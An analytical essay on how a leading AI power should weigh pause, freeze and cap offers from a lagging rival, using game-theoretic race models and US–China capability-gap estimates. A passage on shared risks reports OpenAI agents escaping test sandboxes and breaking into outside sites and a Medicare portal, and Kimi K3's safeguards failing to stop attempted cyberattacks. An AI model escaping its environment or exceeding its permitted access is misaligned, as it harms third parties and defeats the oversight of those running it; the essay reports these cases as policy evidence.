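# How a leading AI power should judge safety cooperation offers from a trailing rival

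## The leader, the laggard and the offer

States that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can offer to cooperate on safety, for example through a pause in training, a ceiling on the power of new models or joint safety work. An offer is harder to judge when it comes from the state that is behind, the laggard. The laggard may want a limit because AI is dangerous, but the limit would also hold back the state that is ahead, the leader, and the laggard may want that too. The leader has to work out how much weight to give each motive before it answers.

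In a simple case, two states are training ever stronger AI models, and one is about six months behind. Its government proposes that both stop training stronger models from the start of next month and let inspectors into their largest data centers. The leader's officials who worry about AI accidents have wanted something like this for a year. The leader's defense ministry points out that the laggard showed no interest in limits until it lost ground. The offer may be motivated by the laggard's weaker position and still reduce the risk of accidents.

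The laggard may propose a halt because it fears a disaster that would hit everyone, itself included, or because a halt would hold the gap at six months when it might otherwise grow to twelve. The motives mix easily, because a government that is afraid of AI in general will be more afraid of its rival's AI. The text of the proposal could be the same whatever the motive. An offer is position-dependent when the laggard would not make it, or would make it on other terms, if it were ahead. Such an offer can still be sincere, since a laggard may want the halt and keep to it faithfully even though it would have rejected the same deal if it were ahead.

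The effect of a deal to train nothing "stronger" also depends on which model sets the limit. If the limit is each side's own best model, the deal is a freeze, and both stop where they are. An equal cap, set for both sides at the level of the leader's best model, means the laggard can use the time to catch up.

Some Chinese observers also suspect that the leader's offers depend on its position. They think the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 essay by a participant in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. (Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities.)

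Some people in the leading country also want a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). So a rival may propose something that some of the leader's own engineers already favor, and the leader cannot tell whether a proposal is good just from who sent it.

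### What the leader compares the offer with

Each side should compare the offer with the no-deal outcome, meaning what it expects to happen if the leader refuses, rather than with the present. In the case above, the leader is six months ahead today. Without a deal, a year from now it might be twelve months ahead, the laggard might have drawn level, or one of them might have lost control of a system. A leader that expects to pull away would lose by freezing the gap at six months, while one that expects its rival to catch up would gain. The two governments' expectations may also conflict. If the leader is sure it will pull away and the laggard is sure it will catch up, neither will see much point in a freeze.

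Suppose the leader values its no-deal outcome at 50 and the laggard values its own at 20, and a deal would raise these to 55 and 35. Both sides gain in absolute terms, the leader by 5 and the laggard by 15, but the leader loses in relative terms because its margin over the laggard shrinks from 30 to 20. A leader that cares only about absolute gains will sign, while one that cares enough about relative gains will refuse or ask for different terms.

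A leading power can have security reasons, not just pride, for caring about the size of its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies have to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because those governments could use AI to repress citizens on a new scale and because AI could shift the balance of power among nations. Someone who accepts that argument will want to know how a safety deal would affect the lead, even if the deal makes everybody safer.

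### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two small models that fit the leader's problem. In both, each state decides on its own whether to stop or race. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the laggard's. Higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | Laggard stops | Laggard races |
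| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The leader does better by racing whatever the laggard does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the laggard stops, and 2 instead of 1 if the laggard races. The same holds for the laggard, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. In a single round of this game, neither side can trust a promise to stop, because the other gains by breaking it. A laggard that proposes a halt does best if the leader believes it and stops while the laggard secretly keeps racing. Stopping makes sense only if something changes the payoffs, such as inspections backed by penalties.

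The trust game, usually called the stag hunt, takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag together, though either can leave and catch a hare alone:

| | Laggard stops | Laggard races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here neither side wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, because stopping together is worth 4 and racing alone is worth only 3. But racing is still the better response to a rival that races, because it is worth 2 and stopping alone is worth only 1. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both stopping and both racing, and which one occurs depends on how confident each side is that the other will stop. Let p be the leader's estimate of the probability that the laggard will really stop. Stopping is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so the leader should stop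 if p is above one half. If stopping alone is worth 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises to two thirds, and a leader who thinks the laggard is more likely than not to be sincere can still reasonably refuse.

Both tables give the two states symmetric payoffs, which a real leader and laggard would not have, and formal models of the AI race drop that assumption. The tables still show why the leader cares which game the laggard thinks it is playing. The same offer is a trap in the prisoner's dilemma and an honest attempt at coordination in the trust game.

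### Why both sides can lose at once

A danger that falls on both states, whoever causes it, can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Suppose any racing, by one side or both, brings a risk of disaster with an expected loss of d to each. Stopping together is still worth 3, but racing alone is now worth 4 − d, racing together 2 − d, and stopping alone 1 − d. Once d is greater than 1, racing alone is worth less than stopping together, and the dilemma has become a trust game. If the other state races, racing is still better than stopping, since 2 − d is always more than 1 − d. But if a second racer adds more than 1 to the expected loss, a state does better to stop alone.

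AI can harm both sides in at least two ways. One is loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people who built it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), turned a German software wiki into a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. The agents reached Germany and Australia even though neither country was running the tests. Geopolitechs recounts American experts telling their Chinese counterparts that if the first serious accident happens in the United States, its effects will quickly reach China.

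The other is misuse by people who answer to neither government. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations in government tests. A criminal group could use a model like that against targets in either country. If only one state restricts access to its most dangerous models, such groups will use the other state's models.

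These incidents show that d is above zero. The dispute is over whether it is large enough to change the game, and nobody has measured it. Both governments have expressed concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), but a state that privately thought d was tiny could express the same concern. Much of the leader's problem is estimating d for itself and then guessing the laggard's estimate.

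### Who leads, and by how much

As of December 2026, the United States is the leader and China the laggard. The US lead is about three to nine months in released models. It is much larger in computing capacity, where the United States has around seven to nine times as much as China.

The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. He took the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and looked up when a publicly available closed model first did as well. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. This estimate of the gap could be too low, because American labs may have reached these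 scores earlier with private models, or too high, because it leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are not public.

The latest overall assessment from the US government's center is older and points to a wider gap. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of roughly six months. In cyber tasks GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, a gap closer to four months. The British institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), put the cyber gap for recent open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American labs six to nine months ahead.

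Some of this disagreement is only about which date to count to. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. The model was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 counting to the first date, 64 days counting to the release of the weights, and 93 days by December 3. The gap also depends on the index. On another index from the same testing firm, Willison found the model already ahead of Fable 5.1 in October, by 55 to 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

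The choice of task can matter more than either. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after the model beat its American rivals in tests of front-end coding, which means building what a user sees on a web page. That month, UK AISI and CAISI tested its ability to attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The hacking result is surely more relevant to a leader worried about security, though the testers called it preliminary.

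Public tests also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is, probably because developers can train on the questions or similar material. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. A similar effect may explain why two estimates from spring 2026 differed. CAISI, whose nine benchmarks included two held-out ones, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind, while the research group Epoch AI found the best open models an average of four months behind on its own index. However, the two did not compare quite the same models, and newer releases have made both figures out of date.

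Percentages are the least helpful measure of the gap, because nobody can convert them into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record.

Computing capacity gives a very different picture. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, and from that the number of chips inside. The estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects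 that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

National estimates also show the United States ahead, which two sites alone could not establish. Freedom Frequency estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity, and Parrack estimates about nine times. The gap in new chips is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Research speed rises less than proportionally with capacity because research is hard to split into parallel tasks. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast.

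None of these figures measures catch-up time, meaning how long the laggard would need to draw level if the leader stood still. Raschka's figure of 93 days is how long ago an American model passed a certain score. China might need longer than that to catch up because it has fewer chips, or much less time if it could copy American methods or steal a model. Because of this danger, Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" without better security. Brookings objects to measuring the gap in months at all. It considers two countries this close to be tied, and holds that the rate of progress matters as much as the gap on a given day.

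A Chinese offer of a freeze would look different depending on the measure used. China is close behind on model tests and has been gaining, so by that measure it would be giving up a fair chance of drawing level. If the measure is chips, it might be asking to stop a race that it expects to lose.

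## How relative position changes what each side gains from a deal

A freeze is only one of the things a laggard can propose, and other proposals would move the lead in other ways.

| Offer | Effect on the lead | Whom it favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze | Holds it at its present size | Whichever side expected to lose ground |
| Equal cap | Shrinks it, to nothing if the cap lasts long enough | The laggard |
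| Ban on one use | None outside that use | The side with less to gain from the use |
| Incident alerts | Little direct effect | Both, but the side that receives more alerts learns more |
| Shared safety research | Small, unless the results also make models more capable | Usually the laggard, which has more to learn |
| Transfer of technology or chips | Shrinks it directly | The laggard |

A freeze can appeal to both sides because it keeps the leader ahead and stops the laggard from falling further behind. Both can expect to gain because neither government knows whether the gap would otherwise grow or shrink. Suppose the gap is six months today, and both expect it to be either zero or twelve months a year from now, with equal probability. The leader might value a twelve-month lead at 10, a six-month lead at 8 and no lead at 0, because it cares more about being ahead than about the size of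 its lead. Racing on gives it 5 on average, and a freeze gives it 8. The laggard might value drawing level at 10, being six months behind at 7 and being twelve months behind at 0, because it fears it could never recover from a twelve-month gap. It also gets 5 on average from racing, and 7 from a freeze. Both therefore gain from a freeze, although the expected gap is six months either way. A freeze also appeals to both if each side is pessimistic about its own prospects.

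An equal cap constrains the leader from the day of signing, while the trailing side gives up nothing until it reaches the cap. The effect also depends on what the two sides cap. A common cap on computing power, for example, would constrain the United States long before China, because the United States has much more computing capacity.

A ban on one use of AI doesn't necessarily affect the race between rivals. In November 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Neither country had to slow its AI research. But under a ban on cyberattacks by AI, the state with the better hacking models, which for now is the United States, would give up more.

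Incident alerts are easy to send, but they can hint at what the sender's AI systems are able to do. The state with the most advanced systems will usually see new kinds of failure first, so it will send more alerts and may reveal more than its rival. Rivals have found ways to keep exchanges of sensitive information balanced. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, but it standardized the sensors and let the observed country inspect the plane before takeoff.

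When the two sides share safety research, the leader fears that the rival will gain more from it. Bucknall and colleagues write that the rival could apply the results to its own systems, or pick up knowledge and resources while working with the leader. Some safety methods also make models more useful. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers that people rate highly. They think research on verification and shared protocols may be better suited to cooperation between rivals.

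Sometimes the leader has good reason to give safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Advanced chips are a harder case, because the same chips can be used to make a model safer or more capable. A trailing rival that wants chips in return for a safety deal is therefore asking the leader to give up some of its advantage.

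### The first model of an AI race

The formal models of this problem start with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster).

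Suppose two teams both know the size of the lead. To win, the trailing team has to set its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the lead. For the trailing team, winning is then worth about s minus the lead, where s is the leader's safety level, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity). The trailing team will therefore undercut the leader if s × enmity is greater than the lead. To avoid being undercut, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 80 percent, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 20 percent.

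In this model, a leader is more careful when its lead is larger, which is a reason against an equal cap. If the cap closes the gap and then expires, the two sides resume the race level with each other, which is when they take the fewest precautions. A freeze would preserve the leader's margin. However, the teams in the model cannot agree to a pause, and the most hostile rivals consider a disaster no worse than losing.

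### When each side would pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give states the option of a pause and let a disaster be much worse than losing. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work. Each chooses once, either to race or to pause. The choice depends on five quantities:

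- The capability gap determines P, a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win. A disaster is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.
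- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build.

A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds of winning, and it improves them more when people are more certain about what they have to build. Racing multiplies the odds by e^B (e ≈ 2.718), where B = (1 − s)/σ is the safety the state gives up, 1 − s, divided by the uncertainty, σ. If the state gives up 0.15 in safety, racing roughly doubles its odds when σ is 0.2 (B = 0.75) and multiplies them by about four and a half when σ is 0.1 (B = 1.5).

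Now take a state whose rival is pausing. If it also pauses, it wins with probability P and there is no danger. If it races, its chance of winning rises to a higher number, P_R, but each win now carries a risk of 1 − s. Racing gains it W × (P_R − P), the value of the extra chance of winning. It costs P_R × (1 − s) × (1 + C), because a disaster takes away a win worth 1 and adds a loss of C. Pausing is at least as good if

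P_R × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ W × (P_R − P)

Dividing both sides by P_R × (1 − s) leaves the fraction (P_R − P)/P_R on the right. That fraction equals (1 − e^−B) times the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The condition for pausing is therefore

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × P(lose) − 1

For example, suppose W is 1 (so losing is worth nothing), racing exactly doubles a state's odds (so 1 − e^−B is 0.5), and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. The leader's threshold is 6.67 × 0.5 × 0.2 − 1, or −0.33, so it will pause when the laggard does, even if it thinks a disaster is no worse than losing. The laggard's threshold is 6.67 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 1, or 1.67, so it will keep to a pause only if it thinks a disaster is worse than losing by at least 1.67 times the difference between losing and winning.

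The laggard has more reason to race than the leader, partly because it gains more. Doubling the odds of winning raises the laggard's chance from 20 to 33 percent, but the leader's only from 80 to 89 percent. The laggard also bears less of the risk from its own racing, because its carelessness causes a disaster only if it wins, and with doubled odds it still loses two times in three.

### The four outcomes

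Roussel and colleagues derive a separate threshold for pausing while the rival races:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1

With the same numbers, this is 0.13 for the leader and 3.53 for the laggard. Comparing the thresholds gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the values of C that produce each outcome, for an 80 percent leader and for two evenly matched states.

| Outcome | What happens | Leader has an 80% chance | Each has a 50% chance |
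| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race | C below 0.13 | C below 0.67 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | C from 0.13 to 1.67 | Does not occur |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Does not occur | C from 0.67 to 1.83 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | C above 1.67 | C above 1.83 |

The trust game arises only when the two states are fairly evenly matched, and with these numbers it disappears once the leader's chance of winning passes about 63 percent. Beyond that point, assuring the laggard that the leader will pause does not help, because a laggard in the subversion range would race anyway. The leader would instead have to change the laggard's payoffs or its view of the danger.

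Making losing less bad lowers the laggard's threshold for keeping to a pause. If W, which reflects how bad losing is, falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the leader can credibly promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, the threshold drops from 1.67 to 0.87. Greater certainty about the technology raises the threshold. It rises to 3.14 when σ, the uncertainty, is 0.1 and the leader's chance of winning is still 80 percent.

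These thresholds show when a state would keep to a pause, but a state can want one at much lower values of C. In this model, a mutual pause leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged and removes a 15 percent risk of disaster, so both sides prefer it to a mutual race at any value of C. A laggard that puts C at 0.5 would welcome a mutual pause but would prefer that only the leader paused. It could make the same offer as a laggard that puts C at 3, but without inspections only the second would keep its word. So a laggard that would keep to a pause without inspections must rate the danger high, and higher than the leader would need to.

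Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and the new AI safety institutes. But the polls are of Americans, and the examples of national policy come mostly from the United States, Britain and South Korea. The laggard's view determines whether a pause holds, and this evidence provides little information about China's. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven accepts that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. It adds that the model predicts only that a pause need not go against a state's self-interest, not that one will happen.

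"Pause" also means something milder in the model than in most proposals, closer to slow, careful development. In the example, if the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader's odds of winning halve from 4:1 to 2:1, so it still wins two times in three. A leader that stopped training AI models altogether would do worse against a rival that kept going. The model therefore makes the subversion outcome look less dangerous for the leader than it would be under a full halt.

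### If the pause changes the odds

In the model, each state has the same chance of winning whether both race or both pause. This assumption is reasonable for a freeze if the gap would have stayed about the same anyway, but it is wrong for an equal cap, which lets the trailing state close the gap.

The assumption is easy to relax. Let Q be a state's chance of winning after a mutual pause, which may now differ from P. The condition for keeping to the pause becomes

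C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − Q/P_R) − 1

Suppose an equal cap lets the laggard draw level, so that Q is 50 percent for both. The leader's threshold rises from −0.33 to 1.92, because it could have had an 89 percent chance by breaking the cap at the start. The laggard's threshold falls from 1.67 to well below zero. The laggard will now keep the deal however small it thinks the danger is, while the leader will keep it only if it thinks the danger is large.

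The same numbers can be used to work out how much of its lead the leader should be willing to give up. A mutual race is worth 0.68 − 0.15C to the leader, and a mutual pause is worth Q. If a disaster is no worse than losing (C = 0), the leader should accept a deal that lowers its chance of winning from 80 percent to as low as 68 percent. If C is 1, it should accept a chance as low as 53 percent. An equal cap that ends in a tie is worth signing once C reaches 1.2, provided both sides keep to it. A leader with C between 1.2 and 1.92 would be better off with the cap than with a race, but even better off if it could cheat.

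*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a fixed speed. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. The follower adds no risk by advancing while it is behind, so it has no safety reason to stop. In the paper's "pacing equilibrium", it races until it draws level. The leader may keep racing, or it may pause and give up its lead. If it pauses and the follower draws level, both eventually advance only as fast as safety research allows. This amounts to an equal cap that rises over time, without a treaty.

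Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, the leader starts exactly at the safe level with a small lead. If the follower will keep racing after it catches up, the leader races too, because racing at once earns it 0.3448 and slowing down earns it 0.3396. If the follower will instead hold to the safe pace, the leader slows down and lets it catch up. When safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms exposed to the existing danger.

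Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a laggard's request for time to catch up before any limit applies to it need not be a trick, since restraint comes about that way in their model. But their assumption that only frontier AI is dangerous seems too strong for states. If AI systems behind the frontier can do serious harm, as the government hacking tests of Kimi K3 suggest, a freeze on the laggard gives the leader some safety that an equal cap would not.

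Even a strict freeze may not keep the odds constant. In a worked example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the gap stays fixed, but after two years growing computing power has cut the time a cheating follower would need to close it from 12 months to 5.74.

### Pausing from behind

A laggard could also pause first, without waiting for a deal. *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a laggard with no chance of winning should stop and prove to the leader that it has stopped. If it is going to lose anyway, it might as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful. The argument needs four things to be true of the laggard's situation:

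- It cannot catch up while both sides keep their present speeds.
- The leader will not slow down enough of its own accord to be overtaken.
- The laggard would rather survive and lose than see AI take over.
- Whoever reaches some critical level of capability first will control the world, so there is no consolation prize for second place.

Three more conditions make it best for the leader to pause in response:

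- The laggard has paused, and the leader would find out if it started again.
- The laggard could not catch up after restarting, as long as the leader restarted too.
- No new way of building AI will appear during the pause that would let the laggard catch up.

If the laggard is certain to lose, it gains from any reduction in risk. A deal can therefore be worthwhile for it even if it thinks the risk is small and doubts that the leader will pause, since even a small chance of a pause lowers the risk a little. A deal can also be worthwhile for the leader even if it thinks the risk is small and doesn't trust the laggard to stay paused, because the leader can always restart.

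This is compatible with Roussel and colleagues' formula, even though the laggard's threshold in that formula keeps rising as its chances get worse, and in the example would reach 2.33 for a laggard certain to lose. The threshold depends only on how the gain from racing compares with the danger, and both are tiny for a laggard with almost no chance of winning. A laggard with a 1 percent chance can raise it to about 2 percent by racing against a pausing leader, and almost any effect on the leader's behavior would matter more than that gain. The laggard cannot have such an effect in their game, because each state chooses without seeing the other's choice.

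The results change if the laggard moves first. Suppose W is still 1, the laggard's C is also 1, and the leader will race unless the laggard's pause persuades it to pause too. A laggard with a 1 percent chance of winning should then pause if it sees at least about a 2 percent chance that the leader will follow. A laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning needs to see at least a 19 percent chance. Some leaders would follow. For example, a leader that has an 80 percent chance of winning and puts C below 0.13 will race if the laggard races and pause if it pauses.

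China does not currently meet the essay's conditions for a laggard, because it still has a fair chance of catching up. Second place may also be worth a lot to a country that cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most powerful model. The United States seems somewhat closer to meeting the leader's conditions, since its advantage in chips would make it hard for China to catch up after both sides restarted, but it would still need a reliable way to detect that China had restarted. By May 2026, the essay's author mostly no longer agreed with the argument, thinking that AI might advance too abruptly for the scenario and that a short pause would not be nearly enough to make AI safe.

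### RAND's less hopeful model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect incentives to keep favoring faster development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until countries build ways to coordinate. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Their report from the research organization RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B (unrelated to the B above). If either country accelerates, both lose c.

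Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore adds 0.5 − x to a country's chance of being first, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, before the shared cost. If that cost is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 2, the dilemma becomes a trust game.

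In the RAND model, a country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, however large the harm c is. Both countries suffer all of that harm once either accelerates, so the second can speed up without adding to the danger. Roussel and colleagues tie the danger to the winner's own choice, so a leader that will probably win has a reason to be careful even against a reckless rival. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two models. A leader gains nothing by holding back alone if a second racer adds little risk, but a strong leader can remove much of the risk without a deal if most of it comes from whoever gets there first.

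Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round AGI may arrive, and if it doesn't, the competitors earn ordinary returns on AI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and a steady pace brings higher returns in the meantime. The closer AGI seems, the more the prize for reaching it first dominates each side's decision, so the same offer could be harder to honor if it is made late in the race.

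The RAND model treats the two countries as identical, so it has no leader or laggard, and the report lists the absence of unequal payoffs as one of its limitations. But the earlier odds can be put into the model's condition. Accelerating alone would raise the leader's chance by 9 percentage points and the laggard's by 13. If c is between about 9 and 13 percent of the prize (A − B), the leader would keep to a mutual baseline pace and the laggard would break it. The laggard's stronger temptation to race therefore follows from the assumption that accelerating multiplies both sides' odds by the same amount, which helps the side with the lower chance more. It does not depend on Roussel and colleagues' account of where the danger comes from.

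## Does an offer that helps the rival have to hurt the leader?

A leader that distrusts its rival can reject almost any offer with a short argument:

1. The laggard proposes only deals that benefit it.
2. Whatever benefits the laggard costs the leader.
3. The leader should therefore refuse.

US Congressman Floyd Spence opposed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. He argued that the Russians would accept a treaty only if it served them, and "if it is in their best interests, it cannot be in our best interest". *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (Malhotra and Ginges, 2010) quotes him at the start of a study of the fixed-pie bias, the belief that one side's gain is always an equal loss to the other, held even when both could gain.

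The first premise is close to true. Governments can misjudge their interests, but they rarely propose a deal they expect to leave them worse off than no deal. The same is true of the leader's own proposals and of every party that willingly signs a treaty, so the case for refusing depends on the second premise.

Some American critics of SALT thought the Soviet Union saw the talks as a zero-sum game, in which each side gains only at the other's expense. A text in the record of a US Senate hearing from the early 1970s described the Soviet approach this way. A rival with this view will look for proposals that hurt the leader, which is a good reason to read its proposals carefully. But the rival can be wrong that one side must lose, and a deal it signs for competitive reasons may still help both sides.

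### What the laggard knows and the leader does not

The argument for refusal is much stronger if the laggard has hidden information. It might know that its chip supply is about to run short, that its newest model has failed, or that it has a data center the leader has never found. The leader then has to ask what must be true for the laggard to want the deal.

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in a 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, and buyers offer even less. This process, called adverse selection, can continue until nobody trades, even though owners of good cars and buyers would both have gained from a sale.

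*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an exercise that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman based on the problem. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owners, with every value equally likely, and it is worth 50 percent more than that to the buyer. The owners know the value and will accept any bid that at least matches it, but the buyer has to bid without knowing it.

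Suppose the buyer bids $60. The owners accept only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so the companies the buyer gets are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer. The buyer loses $15 on average. More generally, an accepted bid of b, up to $100, buys a company worth an average of b/2 to its owners and 0.75b to the buyer, for an average loss of 0.25b. The buyer therefore does best to bid nothing, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owners.

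Most people get this wrong because they reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and $75 to the buyer, so a bid in between should make money. Over 90 percent of the subjects made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75, whether or not real money was at stake. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw their results after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

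A freeze can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, neither side knew whether a six-month gap would close or grow to twelve months, and both preferred to freeze it. Now suppose the laggard does know. If it is about to catch up, racing is worth 10 to it and a freeze only 7, so it makes no offer. If it is about to fall twelve months behind, racing is worth 0, so it proposes a freeze. The leader can infer from the offer that its lead is about to double. Refusing is then worth 10 to the leader and accepting only 8, so it should reject a freeze that it would have accepted if neither side knew how the gap would change.

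This result depends on how much the laggard knows. Suppose it has only a private estimate of its chance of drawing level, and the leader considers every estimate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The laggard will propose a freeze if its estimate is below 70 percent. Laggards that make the offer will then have a 35 percent chance on average, so racing on is worth 6.5 to the leader, which is still less than the 8 it gets from a freeze. This case is probably closer to the truth for AI, because nobody can forecast a year of progress with much confidence. A laggard may know a lot about its own chips and secret sites, but it knows much less about what the leader will do next.

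The leader has secrets too, including unreleased models. If it accepts an offer quickly, the laggard should wonder whether the leader has seen its own progress slowing. Talking may help both of them. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues note that even cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make without giving anything up, may reduce the problem of hidden information in markets for lemons and in the company exercise.

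### When both sides can lose together

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result in 1982, known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose traders start with the same beliefs and have already made every trade that would benefit them all. If some of them then receive private information, that information alone cannot lead them to trade, because each trader would realize that anyone willing to take the other side must have information that favors it.

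The theorem supports refusal only if the two sides have no mutually beneficial trade left to make. Two states in a dangerous race still have one, since both would be better off if both slowed down. The laggard may want the deal because of something it knows, but it may also want to avoid a deadly accident.

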